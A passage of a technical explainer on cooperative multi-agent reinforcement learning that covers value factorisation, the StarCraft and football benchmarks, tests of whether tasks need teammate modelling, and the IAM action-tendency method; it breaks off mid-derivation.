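# Modelling teammates' action tendencies from partial observations in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

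## Background: teams that learn from partial views

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, or agents, learn by trial and error to do one job together. The agents might steer warehouse robots, set neighbouring traffic lights or control the soldiers in a computer game. They all receive the same reward, so none of them gains at another's expense. But each agent sees only part of the scene and has to act without knowing what the others are about to do, so agents with the same aim can still get in each other's way.

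One remedy is for each agent to model its teammates by learning to predict what they are likely to do, or what they expect it to do. During training, the agent receives a small extra reward when expectations and behaviour agree. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method, called IAM, in *Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

### Rewards and Q-values

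Ordinary reinforcement learning has a single agent. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. Nobody tells it which action was right, so it has to use the rewards to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

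Many methods find a policy by way of Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is an estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ now and acting well from then on. Q-learning, the best-known method, corrects this estimate after every step:

$$Q_{new}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{old}(s,a) + \alpha\,\Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{old}(s',b)\Bigr)$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and a fresher one. The fresher estimate is the reward $r$ just received plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ in the next state $s'$. The temporal-difference error is the fresher estimate minus the old one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on the fresher estimate. If the old estimate is 1, the reward is 2, the episode ends there and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 1.1.

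While it learns, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random so that it keeps trying alternatives. This rule is called ε-greedy. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. The network then trains on past experience stored in a replay buffer, and an older copy of the network computes the training targets so that they do not shift at every update.

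### The formal model of a team

The standard model for a team with a shared reward and separate views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- a set of $n$ agents;
- a set $S$ of states, with a probability distribution over the starting state;
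- a set $A_i$ of actions for each agent $i$, where one action from every agent makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- a transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, which gives the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, which gives the whole team one number;
- a set $O_i$ of local observations for each agent, and a function that gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action;
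- a horizon, which is the number of steps before the task ends, or a discount factor $\gamma$.

The state is a complete description of the environment, and no agent sees all of it. Agent $i$ has only its own history $\tau_i$, the sequence of its past observations and actions, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. A policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory, so most methods give each agent a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what the agent has seen.

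Separate views make the problem much harder. If every agent saw the full state, one could solve the task as though a single controller moved all the agents, then give each agent its part of the solution. With partial views, each agent needs a plan for every history it might encounter. For two agents with two actions and two possible observations each, Amato's counting formula gives 128 deterministic policies per agent in a three-step task, and 16,384 for the pair. A fourth step raises the number for the pair to over a billion.

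### Two agents and two enemies

Agents can fail to coordinate even in a one-step task with two actions. Suppose two agents each choose which of two enemies to attack. Each agent alone is too weak to do much damage, so the team earns a reward of 2 if both attack the same enemy and 1 if they split.

| | Agent 2 attacks enemy 1 | Agent 2 attacks enemy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 attacks enemy 1 | 2 | 1 |
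| Agent 1 attacks enemy 2 | 1 | 2 |

Attacking enemy 1 together is as good as attacking enemy 2 together, so agent 1's best choice depends entirely on what agent 2 will do. If agent 2 attacks enemy 1 with probability $p$, then agent 1 earns an average of $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$ by attacking enemy 1 and $p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p$ by attacking enemy 2. Enemy 1 is the better target when $p$ is above one half, and enemy 2 when it is below. At exactly one half, both average 1.5. Two agents that choose at random pick the same target only half the time, so they average 1.5 instead of the 2 they would get by always matching.

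Independent Q-learning is the simplest way to train such a team. Each agent runs ordinary Q-learning on its own observations and the shared reward, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Its Q-values average over what its teammates did during training, so in this game the values are $1+p$ and $2-p$. But agent 2 is also learning, so $p$ keeps changing and agent 1's learned values become outdated. This non-stationarity removes the guarantee of convergence that Q-learning has with a single agent.

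Accurate values would not be enough either. Amato points out that when several joint policies are equally good, each agent's own Q-values can be tied even though the joint values are not. In the example, each agent could correctly learn that either target is worth 2 if its partner makes the right choice, but still be unable to tell which target the partner will pick.

The agents could choose the same target by following a fixed rule, such as always attacking the lower-numbered enemy. Such a rule is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works because the whole team learned it together. It can fail when agents have partial views. If agent 1 sees both enemies and agent 2 sees only enemy 2, agent 1 will attack enemy 1 while agent 2 attacks enemy 2. To avoid this split, agent 1 would have to work out what agent 2 can see.

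### Training together, acting apart

Researchers mostly train teams in simulators, where the training program can access everything. In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's observations and actions during training, but afterwards each agent acts on its own view alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls CTDE the dominant approach to cooperative problems and describes it as a design principle that covers many algorithms. Amato notes that nobody seems to have defined it formally, and takes it to include any information or coordination that is available in learning but not in execution. This includes teammates' policies, so during training an algorithm can find out what a teammate would do without a learned model of that teammate.

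One family of CTDE methods relies on value factorisation. It builds a Q-value for the whole team, usually written $Q_{tot}$, out of the agents' individual Q-values. Value decomposition networks (VDN) simply add them up:

$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$$

Training compares $Q_{tot}$ with the team reward plus the discounted team value at the next step, and backpropagates the error through the sum into every agent's network. After training, each agent keeps its own network and takes the action to which that network assigns the highest value. Raising any one term raises the sum, so the agents' separate best choices together form the best joint action according to $Q_{tot}$. This property is called the individual-global-max principle. The individual $Q_i$ are trained only so that their sum matches the target, so they are not strictly estimates of future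 reward, which matters for any method that infers an agent's action tendencies from them.

A sum of per-agent values can represent the team's value in only some tasks. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a two-agent game in which the team's reward is 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The closest sum values these outcomes at 6.5, 2.5 and −1.5. If agent 1 must first choose between this game and another whose reward is always 7, it can choose wrongly, because the sum values the 8 at only 6.5.

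QMIX, the method that Rashid and colleagues propose, replaces the sum with a learned mixing network:

$$Q_{tot} = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_n;\, s), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every agent } i$$

The second condition is monotonicity, which means that raising one agent's Q-value never lowers the team's value. QMIX enforces this by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. Separate small networks produce those weights from the full state $s$, so the individual values can combine differently in different states. The agents still find the best joint action by choosing separately, and they don't need the mixing network after training. QMIX can represent the 8, 1, 0 game exactly.

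Monotonic mixing cannot represent the game with two enemies, because each agent's best action in the table depends on what the other does at the same moment. If training samples all four combinations equally often, the closest sum values every cell at 1.5, which gives neither agent a reason to prefer either target. The closest monotonic functions do not reliably coordinate the agents either. One values a joint attack on enemy 2 at 2 and the other three cells at 4/3. Another values one of the split attacks at 1 and the other three cells at 5/3. Both have the same squared error, but the first leads the agents to attack the same enemy and the second leads them to attack different ones.

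QMIX does better when one joint action is clearly best. Rashid and colleagues show that it still finds the best pair of actions if the two matched cells give rewards of 2 and 8. In the tied game, real training is not uniform either, and once both agents favour the same enemy, their experience strengthens that preference. This can take a while, because two agents on different targets may each learn that switching gives a higher reward, and if both switch in the same update, they have only swapped enemies.

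Later factorisations relax the restriction. QPLEX, for instance, can in principle represent every team value that satisfies the individual-global-max principle. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that training under QPLEX can still settle on an inferior joint action if it starts near one.

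The common alternative to factorisation is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) adapted a popular single-agent method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to teams. PPO limits how far one update can move a policy. In the team version, MAPPO, each agent's policy uses only its local observation, while a value function with access to global information estimates future reward. The value function is used only during training, to make the updates less noisy. If it also receives only local information, the method is called independent PPO (IPPO).

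### Action tendency and intrinsic reward

Zhang and colleagues use the term action tendency for how strongly an agent leans towards each of its available actions, including those it does not take. In a value-based method such as QMIX, the tendency is the whole list of Q-values that the agent assigns to its actions after a given history, whereas an ε-greedy choice depends only on which Q-value is the largest. In a policy-gradient method, the tendency can be read from the probabilities $\pi_i(\cdot \mid \tau_i)$.

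In the game with two enemies, suppose agent 2 attacks enemy 1 six times in ten. Under independent learning, agent 1's Q-values are then 1.6 for enemy 1 and 1.4 for enemy 2. If agent 2 attacks enemy 1 nine times in ten, they are 1.9 and 1.1. Agent 1 attacks enemy 1 in both cases, so an observer who recorded only its actions would see no change. But its tendency is nearly even in the first case and strongly favours enemy 1 in the second, and a little more learning could reverse the slight preference in the first. Comparing tendencies can therefore reveal a disagreement between teammates, or a fragile agreement, before it appears in their actions.

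To act on such a comparison, the training algorithm needs some way to feed it back to the agents, and the usual way is an intrinsic reward. This is an extra reward that the learning algorithm computes for itself. The environment's own reward to the team is, by contrast, the extrinsic or team reward. The general form for agent $i$ is

$$r_i = r^{ext} + \beta\, r_i^{int}$$

where $r^{ext}$ is the team reward, $r_i^{int}$ the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ a weight that the researcher sets. The team reward is the same for everyone, while the intrinsic reward can differ from agent to agent. It might pay for visiting unfamiliar situations, for influencing a teammate, or for matching what teammates expect. At $\beta = 0$ the agents learn from the team reward alone.

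The choice of $\beta$ matters because an intrinsic reward changes what the agents learn to do. In the game above, the reward for a matched attack is 1 higher than for a split. If the intrinsic reward runs from −1 to 0, any $\beta$ above 1 could outweigh that difference. Amato warns that intrinsic rewards can bias learning and make a team perform worse than it would with the plain method when they do not suit the task, and suggests trying a standard method first. Agents do not need rewards to act, so the intrinsic reward is no longer used after training, and a fair test measures only how well the team does the original task.

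### StarCraft and football as test beds

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced SMAC, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, as a test of decentralised control. A separate agent controls each allied unit, and the game's scripted AI commands the enemy. Many battles are named after the two armies, so 5m_vs_6m sets five marines against six. Each agent can see up to a distance of nine and shoot up to a distance of six. It observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every unit in sight, and also the last action of each ally in sight. It cannot tell a teammate out of sight from a dead one. An agent can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy by number, so agreeing on a target means choosing the same attack action, much as in the table above. The agents need to concentrate fire without spending more shots on an enemy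 than it takes to kill it. The default team reward depends on damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for victory, though researchers can switch to a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The main measure is the win rate, the share of test battles that the team wins, and running out of time counts as a defeat. SMACv2 is a later version with more randomness.

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) presents a simulated football game with realistic physics, known as GRF. It includes full matches and the Academy, a set of 11 shorter scenarios, most of which are attacking drills. In one drill, three attackers near the penalty box face a defender and a goalkeeper. A player has 19 actions, including moves in eight directions, three kinds of pass and a shot. Most drills end after 400 frames, or sooner if someone scores, the attackers lose the ball or play stops.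 Under the basic reward, the team receives +1 for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one and nothing for good passes or runs, so it may go a long time without any signal early in training. Zhang and colleagues use this goals-only setting. The simulator also offers a denser reward that gives credit for bringing the ball closer to the opponent's goal. Yu and colleagues train with dense rewards, so scores from the two settings are not directly comparable. The usual measure is the share of attempts that end in a goal. Partial views matter less here than in StarCraft. Yu and colleagues note that in their drills each player's observation already describes the full state, so a player mainly has to guess its teammates' next actions.

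## Checking whether the task needs a model of teammates

A teammate model works from the agent's own observations and memory, so at best it helps the agent make better use of information it already has. This can help only if a teammate's next action affects which action is best for the agent, the teammate does not simply follow a fixed routine, and the agent's own view contains some clue to what the teammate will do. Some popular test tasks do not meet all three conditions. A researcher can check this with ordinary training runs before building a teammate model.

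### Winning without looking

If a battle always starts from the same state, and the same joint action in the same state always has the same result, then there is a best sequence of joint actions, and each agent can play back its own part of it. If the plan has agent 3 attack enemy 2 at step 12, agent 3 can do so without using its observations, because the battle has always reached the same point by then. A policy that uses only the step number and the agent's own number is called open-loop, while one that responds to observations is called closed-loop.

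An open-loop team does not use observations, so hiding part of the scene does not affect it. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *SMACv2* that a task without randomness cannot have meaningful partial observability. Partial observability is meaningful in their sense when one agent sees something that matters for another agent's choice, and the other agent does not know it and cannot infer it from its own observation. Information that no agent can discover does not count, because it cannot help the team solve the task.

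Two versions of MAPPO and QMIX were trained on SMAC's maps to test whether the benchmark is random enough to require observations. The closed-loop agents received their usual observations plus the step number, while the open-loop agents received only the step number and their own agent number. Both versions could use the full state during training. The open-loop teams did worse overall, but open-loop MAPPO matched the closed-loop version on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, it did much worse than the closed-loop version but still won often. Open-loop MAPPO learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, where open-loop QMIX did well. The open-loop approach failed altogether on only four of the 14 maps: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

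The open-loop agents still had some indirect information about where the enemies were. At every step, SMAC gives each agent a list of its available actions, which includes attacking a particular enemy only when that enemy is within range. Ellis and colleagues left this list in place. The results therefore show how well a team can do with the timestep and that list, which is slightly more information than a fixed sequence of actions would use.

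They also measured how much the team Q-values of trained QMIX teams depend on what the agents see. They hid some or all of the features in the observations and the state, then trained a new network to predict the original team Q-values from what remained. With everything hidden, the typical error peaked at about 15% of the average Q-value and stayed between 5% and 10% for most of an episode. The new network made some errors even with nothing hidden, and hiding everything added at most 7 percentage points to them on any SMAC map.

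A later paper, *GlobeDiff* (2026), reports that narrowing the agents' sight range in SMAC lowered MAPPO's performance by only 0.03. Its experiments therefore use a modified SMAC that hides the enemies' types and hit points.

### What SMACv2 changed

SMACv2 starts every battle differently, so a fixed routine is useless. It draws unit types at random, with the same probabilities in training and testing, and randomises the starting positions. In some battles the two armies start as mirror images on opposite sides of the map, and in others the enemies surround the allied team. Each unit type has its true sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II instead of SMAC's uniform ones, except that no attack range is shorter than 2. There are maps with 5, 10 or 20 units on each side, and harder ones with 10 against 11 or 20 against 23.

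Open-loop agents could not learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map. Hiding all features added at least 12 percentage points to the error on the five-unit maps, compared with at most 7 on SMAC.

Randomness makes agents use their observations, but not necessarily those of their teammates. In SMAC, units start close together and can see further than they can shoot, so an agent can usually see what it needs to for itself. Ellis and colleagues therefore added an optional setting called the extended partial observability challenge. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is within sight range. For every other agent, a single random draw makes that enemy invisible for the rest of the battle with probability $1-p$. At the recommended setting of $p = 0$, only the first agent to spot an enemy can ever see it.

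With six agents against five enemies, MAPPO and QMIX nearly solved some maps at $p = 1$ but struggled to reach even modest win rates at $p = 0$. Results at $p = 0.5$ were about as poor as at $p = 0$. The gap between $p = 1$ and $p = 0$ shows how much the missing information hurts the team's performance. This gap was small until the researchers removed the list of available actions, which suggests that agents can infer from the list much of what the task is supposed to hide.

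### Giving agents the full picture

If hidden information is holding a team back, agents that see everything should do better. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this on SMACv2 in *AgentMixer* by giving MAPPO agents the full state in both training and test battles. These agents did about as well as agents with partial views, so the researchers concluded that global information is not important for learning in SMACv2.

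This result counts against using a teammate model to reconstruct hidden information. If the true state doesn't help MAPPO, an agent's guess at what a teammate can see probably won't either. But the full state does not include what teammates are about to do, so in the earlier game with two enemies, both agents could see everything and still attack different targets.

The same paper contains a rough test of whether knowing teammates' actions helps. Li and colleagues ran two versions of a method called MAT, both of which let agents see everyone's observations. In the standard version, agents choose actions in a fixed order, and each knows what the earlier ones have chosen. In the other version, they choose without this knowledge. Win rates with this knowledge were 13 to 18 percentage points higher on three of the six maps, about the same on two, and 20 points lower on one. Advance knowledge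 of teammates' actions may therefore help on some SMACv2 maps, but the benefit is inconsistent even when the knowledge is perfect, and a learned model's predictions would be imperfect.

Even if agents would do much better with full information, a teammate model may not help. Dec-Tiger, a small standard problem used as an example in *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023), shows why. Two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening loses the team 1 point per agent and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. If both agents open the same door, the team gains 20 points if it is safe and loses 50 if it hides the tiger. If they open different doors, the team loses 100.

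Suppose that both agents have listened once and have one step left. If each opens the door that it believes to be safe, the average result is

$$0.85^2 \times 20 \;+\; 0.15^2 \times (-50) \;+\; 2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 \times (-100) \approx -12.2$$

Most of the loss comes from the 25.5% of cases where the agents heard different things. Listening again loses only 2 points in total, so it is the better choice. If the agents could share what they had heard and opened a door only when they agreed, they would average about 12.8. Each agent's private information is therefore very valuable to the other. But an agent can infer what its partner heard only from what it heard itself, so a teammate model could not recover the missing information.

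### Adding noise to SMAC

SMACv2 varies the start of a battle, but on its standard maps the agents still observe everything in sight accurately. Phan and colleagues built MessySMAC to add sensor noise as well. It keeps the original SMAC maps but flips the sign of the measured values in an observation with probability $\varphi$, and it makes the agents take $K$ random steps before the battle officially starts, while the enemy can already attack. Researchers can raise $\varphi$ and $K$ gradually to see how a method's performance changes on a familiar map.

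With $\varphi = 15\%$ and $K = 10$, MAPPO made notable progress on only one of six maps. The researchers' own method, which trains the team's value function on a learned combination of all the agents' memories instead of the true state, did best on all six. On the original SMAC maps, it was competitive but not clearly better than its rivals. Accounting for what each agent has actually observed therefore showed a clear advantage only when observations were noisy and starting states varied.

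### Measuring what trained agents do

Comparisons of scores can show that agents need information, but they don't reveal how the agents coordinate. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, combine one comparison of scores with several measures from information theory. The comparison is the memory gap:

$$\Delta_{Mem} = J(\pi_{RNN}) - J(\pi_{FF})$$

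Here $J$ is a team's average return (the total reward it collects in an episode), $\pi_{RNN}$ is a recurrent policy, which has memory, and $\pi_{FF}$ is a feed-forward policy, which reacts only to the current observation. The researchers train the two policies in pairs with the same random seed, then apply a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones.

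The other measures use entropy, written $\mathbb{H}(X)$, which is the amount of uncertainty about $X$. An even choice between two targets has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Conditional mutual information is the amount by which learning $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$ for someone who already knows $Z$:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = \mathbb{H}(X \mid Z) - \mathbb{H}(X \mid Y, Z)$$

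Let $o^i_t$ and $a^i_t$ be agent $i$'s observation and action at step $t$, $m^i_t$ its memory, and $\tau^i_{t-1}$ its history up to the previous step. The main measures are then:

- History-action relevance, $I(m^i_t; a^i_t \mid o^i_t)$, is how much an agent's memory reveals about its action beyond what its current observation reveals.
- Private information flow, $I(\tau^i_{t-1}, o^i_t; a^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1}, o^j_t)$, is how much agent $i$'s history and observation reveal about agent $j$'s action beyond what agent $j$'s own history and observation reveal.
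- Action-action coupling, $I(a^i_t; a^j_t \mid o^i_t, o^j_t)$, is how much one agent's action reveals about another's at the same step, given what both currently see.
- Directed action information, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau^i_{t-1}; a^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1})$, is how much agent $i$'s past reveals about agent $j$'s next action beyond what agent $j$'s own past reveals, averaged over an episode of $T$ steps.

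Dividing each measure by the uncertainty that it could have removed gives a normalised score between 0 and 1.

Two simple teams show how the measures differ. In both, the agents see the same two undamaged enemies at every step. One team follows a rota, with both agents attacking enemy 1 on odd steps and enemy 2 on even steps. In the other team, agent 1 picks a target at random each time, and agent 2 attacks whichever enemy it saw agent 1 attack a step earlier. Leaving aside the first step, the measures for agent 2's action are as follows, in bits:

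| | Rota | Following agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| History-action relevance | 1 | 0 |
| Action-action coupling | 1 | 0 |
| Directed action information | 0 | 1 |
| Private information flow | 0 | 0 |

The team with the rota uses memory and coordinates perfectly, but neither agent needs a model of the other. High coupling with no directed information therefore suggests a convention. In the other team, agent 2's action depends on what its teammate did.

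The exact private information flow is zero in both cases, as it is whenever agents act alone. Such an agent chooses using its own history, its current observation and perhaps its own random draw. Once the formula accounts for that history and observation, a teammate's history cannot help predict the choice. Estimates can still be positive because researchers have to summarise long histories and work from limited samples, so some of the effect of an agent's own observation appears to come from its teammate.

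The published scores show signs of this. On a simulated ant robot, IPPO agents without memory have a normalised history-action relevance of 0.46, even though they cannot use their history. Private information flow, on which these agents score 0.50, is open to the same error, so it is weak evidence that a task requires agents to know what their teammates know.

### The audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO teams, with and without memory, on 37 scenarios from widely used test suites, with ten random seeds each. The suites include SMAX, a reimplementation of the StarCraft battles with maps in the style of SMAC and SMACv2. The particle environments (MPE) are small tasks in which agents move in two dimensions, for instance to cover separate landmarks. In MaBrax, each agent controls part of a robot's body. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards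 but their own. Overcooked is a cooking game whose second version hides some information from each player.

Mutual information estimates tend to be above zero even when the variables are unrelated. The researchers therefore shuffled each agent's actions within each episode, recalculated every measure, and counted an effect as present only if the real value was higher than the average shuffled one. They counted memory as helpful only if the memory gap was also statistically significant.

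| Suite | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action-action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, SMAC maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
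| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Memory improved results in only 43% of the scenarios, and MPE was the only suite in which every scenario met all four criteria. For the three information measures, a "no" in this table is stronger evidence than a "yes". The researchers took the highest value for any agent under any training method, so one agent under one method was enough for a "yes". The shuffling test is also lenient. It breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own observations, so it cannot reveal when an estimate reflects that link rather than a teammate's influence. Private information flow still seems to detect something real, since it appears in far more layouts of Overcooked V2 than of the original game, which is fully observable.

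Memory helped on all 12 SMAX maps, which seems to conflict with the success of open-loop teams on SMAC. Memory may have helped because it lets a recurrent network count steps, which is most of what an open-loop routine needs. In SMAX, memory helped most on 2s3z and 3s5z, where open-loop MAPPO had matched the full version in SMAC. SMAX is a different simulator, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a benefit from memory does not by itself show that agents are working out anything about their teammates.

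The redesigned maps did not clearly make teammates' information more important. Private information flow appeared in two thirds of the SMAX maps in both styles. Coupling between simultaneous actions disappeared on the SMACv2-style maps, as one might expect if random starts had broken up fixed routines. Directed information remained on two of the three SMACv2-style maps.

All these measures describe the behaviour of particular trained teams, and the best possible policy might behave differently. In Hanabi, players have to work out why a partner gave a particular clue, yet memory made no significant difference even after ten billion training steps. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to IPPO and MAPPO failing to make good use of memory, so a stronger method might still benefit from having memory.

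A handicapped team's success is firmer evidence than its failure. If agents with no observations reach a certain score, observations are not necessary for that score. If they fail, they may not have found a routine that exists, as with open-loop MAPPO on 2c_vs_64zg. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) reports such successes in the Prediction Game, which rewards agents for predicting one another, and in some MaBrax tasks, where agents that saw nothing still earned non-trivial returns.

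### A procedure for a new task

The tests that are most decisive and need the least compute should come first. Each comparison needs at least five random seeds per version, because with four pairs the one-sided Wilcoxon p-value is 0.0625 even if one version wins all four, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

1. Train a standard method such as MAPPO or QMIX with memory. If it already succeeds almost every time, a teammate model has little left to improve.
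2. Train it again with only the step number and agent number as input. Remove any list of available actions from both versions and let invalid actions do nothing. If the scores match, a fixed routine is enough and there is no need to go further.
3. Give the agents the full state in testing as well as in training. If they do no better, reconstructing a teammate's view is unlikely to help, but predicting its actions still might.
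4. Let the agents choose in order, with each one seeing the choices already made. If even this does not help, a model that only guesses those choices probably won't either.
5. Train a small network to predict a teammate's next action from one agent's own history, and another to predict it from the step number alone. If the step number works just as well, the teammate is following a routine. If neither does better than always guessing the most common action, the agent's view contains no useful clue.
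6. Compare agents with and without memory, and calculate action-action coupling and directed action information. No benefit from memory counts against a model that infers a teammate's intentions from its past behaviour. Strong coupling with little directed information points to a convention.

Published results already cover parts of this procedure for StarCraft. The map 2s3z fails step 2, because open-loop MAPPO did as well there as full MAPPO, although the open-loop version still had the list of available actions. 5m_vs_6m passes that step. In its SMAX version, recurrent MAPPO has a normalised score of 0.10 for directed action information and only 0.02 for coupling, so a teammate's past helps slightly in predicting an agent's next action. The SMACv2 maps also pass step 2, but giving MAPPO the full state did not help at step 3, and the MAT results at step 4 were mixed. On those maps, predicting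 what teammates will do looks more promising than reconstructing what they see.

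## Predicting a teammate's action from one agent's own view

Researchers building a teammate model must choose what it predicts and what information it uses. If an agent uses the model while acting, the model's input is limited to that agent's own view, but during training the algorithm can check the model's predictions against what the teammate actually saw and did.

### What to predict

The simplest target is the teammate's next action. The model assigns a probability to each available action, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(a_j)$, where $a_j$ is the action that teammate $j$ took. The loss is small when the model gave that action a high probability. Many methods require agents to share their actions. To reduce this communication between robots, Luo, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation*, have each agent estimate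 its neighbours' actions from local information. They tested this on a task with two robot arms.

Actions reveal only part of a teammate's tendency. In the game with two enemies, an ε-greedy agent with Q-values of 1.6 and 1.4 attacks enemy 1 as often as one with Q-values of 1.9 and 1.1, so a model trained only on actions cannot distinguish a weak preference from a strong one.

The training algorithm can avoid this by using the teammate's full tendency as the target, either its action probabilities or its whole list of Q-values. The usual loss for Q-values, the squared distance between the predicted and true lists, can be misleading. For example, (1.6, 1.4) and (2.6, 2.4) express the same preference but are 1.41 apart, while (1.6, 1.4) and (1.4, 1.6) express opposite preferences but are only 0.28 apart. In VDN, all of an agent's Q-values can shift by the same amount by accident, because adding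 1 to all of one agent's Q-values and subtracting 1 from all of another's leaves the team's total unchanged. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them removes the problem.

A model can also predict the teammate's observation, which covers what the teammate knows as well as what it will do. But much of an observation may not affect the teammate's choice of action, and the loss penalizes errors in those parts too.

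Several recent systems use a learned summary code, a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from the agent's history. Training determines what each number represents by requiring the code to support predictions about the teammate. The agent then uses the code itself to choose its actions.

### Imagining a teammate's view

The most direct input is the agent's own history, which a recurrent network summarises. Alternatively, the agent can form an imagined observation by re-centring its own observation on a teammate. Zhang and colleagues do this by subtracting the teammate's position from every position the agent can see, which requires no learned parameters.

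Suppose agent 1 sees agent 2 at (0, 1) and an enemy at (3, 1). Subtracting (0, 1) from everything gives agent 2's view:

| | As agent 1 sees it | Re-centred on agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Agent 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Enemy | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |

The enemy's distance also changes, from about 3.2 to 3. Its health, shield and unit type stay the same.

The imagined observation can contain only what both agents see. In one dimension, an agent at 0 with a sight range of 9 sees from −9 to 9, and a teammate at 6 with the same range sees from −3 to 15. Their views overlap from −3 to 9. That covers 12 of the teammate's 18 units, so a third of the teammate's view is missing. For a sight range $R$ and a distance $d$ between the agents, the shared fraction is $1 - d/(2R)$.

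The loss is greater on a flat map, where each agent sees a disc. At the same distance of 6, the two discs share about 58% of their area. If the teammate is 9 away, at the edge of the agent's sight, they share about 39%.

The missing part can matter a lot. Suppose an enemy is at 12 in the one-dimensional example. The teammate can see it and, with SMAC's shooting range of 6, can attack it. The agent cannot see it, and SMAC fills the entries for unseen units with zeros, so the imagined observation will show no enemy there and give the model no basis for predicting an attack on it.

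An enemy at −6 causes the opposite problem, because the agent sees it and the teammate does not. The calculation should leave out anything beyond the teammate's range. The calculation also cannot recover what the teammate saw earlier, or terrain around the teammate that the agent cannot see. These problems do not arise in the football drills that Zhang and colleagues use, where every player observes the whole scene.

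### IAM's action model

IAM gives each agent $i$ an action model $F_i$ with the same network structure as its Q-function. Training minimises

$$L^{AM} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl\| F_i(o_i, \cdot\,; \omega_i) - Q_i(o_i, \cdot\,; \theta_i) \bigr\|_2^2$$

where $o_i$ is the agent's real observation, the dot stands for all its actions, and $\omega_i$ and $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the two networks. The action model therefore learns to reproduce the agent's own Q-values. It needs no data on what teammates saw or did.

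To compute the intrinsic reward, IAM feeds the model an imagined observation for each visible teammate and penalises the distance between the model's output and the agent's current Q-values. Going by the equations, this output is what the agent would prefer if it were in the teammate's position and saw only the shared part of the scene. Zhang and colleagues describe it more broadly, as the teammates' prediction of what the agent will do.

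This is a reasonable stand-in when both agents should take the same numbered action, such as attacking enemy 1. It is less suitable for movement, since agents on opposite sides of an enemy have to move in opposite directions to approach it. It may also fail when teammates have different abilities, because a healer's preferences are little help in predicting a soldier's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they made no special provision for mixed teams.

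They justify using the agent's own Q-values as targets with an analysis of VDN. In simplified notation, the analysis splits an agent's Q-value into three parts:

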